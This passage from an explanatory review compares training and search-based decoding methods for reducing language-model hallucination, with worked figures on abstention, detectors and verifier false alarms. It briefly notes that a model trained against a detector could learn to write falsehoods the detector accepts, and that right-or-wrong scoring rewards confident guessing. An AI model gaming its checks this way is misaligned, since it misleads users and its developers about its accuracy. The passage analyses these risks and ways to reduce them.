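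Both approaches can make a model decline to answer. With search, an operator can change the verifier's threshold at any time, but a poor verifier will make the model decline many questions it could have answered correctly. With Obeso and colleagues' probe, a 70-billion-parameter model gave only about half as many correct answers. A trained model needs no separate verifier, but it has to learn when its confidence is too low. A model trained with a single penalty for errors may learn only one level of caution.

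### Facts the model never learned

Tian and colleagues tested their tuned model by having it write biographies of people who weren't in the tuning data, so it couldn't have learned those people's details during tuning. It must have become better at choosing claims it had a good chance of getting right. SHARS has a similar effect when it drops a doubtful claim and lets the model write about something else, but neither method can supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a person's birthplace.

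Adding missing facts through fine-tuning is risky. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and then raised it, possibly because the model learned to state things it had no basis for knowing. Fine-tuning also wouldn't cover facts that appear after training ends.

The clearest advantage of tree search over training is that, with access to documents, it can check facts newer than the model's training data. But a trained model can also be given those documents. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model trained on right-or-wrong scoring still does best by making up an answer when the search engine finds nothing useful.

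### Using both

Tian and colleagues also ran DoLa on their tuned models. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.4% on Llama-1's biographies and from 70.7% to 76.7% on its medical answers. Llama-2 was already more accurate, and with DoLa its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 86.5% on biographies and rose by only about a point on medical answers. Training and decoding can therefore work together, but decoding helped the better model less. REVERSE combines them differently, by training a model to mark doubtful phrases that a program then resamples.

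A detector is less useful as the verifier in a search after it has been used as a training reward, because training removes the errors it catches. Suppose 20% of a model's text blocks contain an error, and a detector catches 80% of those while flagging 10% of the good blocks. Of every 100 blocks, 16 have errors it catches and 4 have errors it misses. If training removes three quarters of the first kind and none of the second, 4 of each kind remain. The error rate has fallen from 20% to 8%, but the detector now catches only half of the errors, and the share of its flags that are correct has fallen from 67% to about 30%.

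The model could also learn to write falsehoods that the detector accepts, much as a long search can find text that a verifier scores too highly. Tian and colleagues' human ratings suggest that this was not a serious problem for their biographies. A developer can reduce the risk by using different evidence in training and search, such as a trained detector for the reward and retrieved documents for the search.

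### Does search help less as models improve?

If a search removes a fixed share of errors, its benefit shrinks as the base model gets better. Removing 30% of the errors raises accuracy by 12 percentage points for a model that is wrong 40% of the time, but by 3 points for one that is wrong 10% of the time. The program still has to check every block, so each corrected error takes about four times as much checking with the better model. False alarms also make up a larger share of the verifier's flags.

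The experiments don't settle whether that share stays fixed. Token-Guard gained less with Qwen3-8B than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. But on TriviaQA, Monitoring Decoding removed 23% of the errors of Gemma-2-2B, 21% of those of Llama-2-7B and 30% of those of Llama-3-8B, the most accurate of the three. A much larger reference model checked the output of each. The developer of a leading model may have no better model to use for this, so Monitoring Decoding is least useful for the strongest base models.

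The kind of error that remains also affects how well a verifier works. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a verifier that resamples the model would miss a growing share of the remaining errors. A verifier that checks documents would not have this weakness.

Recent commercial models have quickly become more factual without users having to change anything. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes the company's efficient model, released in October 2026, as a significant step up on factuality. On an internal test at low reasoning effort, its error rate was 16.7%, more than two thirds lower than the 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, released about three months earlier in July, as reported in Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026). The two models may differ in many ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training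 for factuality. They also can't be compared with the biography or trivia scores, because the questions differ. About one in six of GPT-6.1 Terra's results on the test was still wrong, so a good verifier could find many errors.
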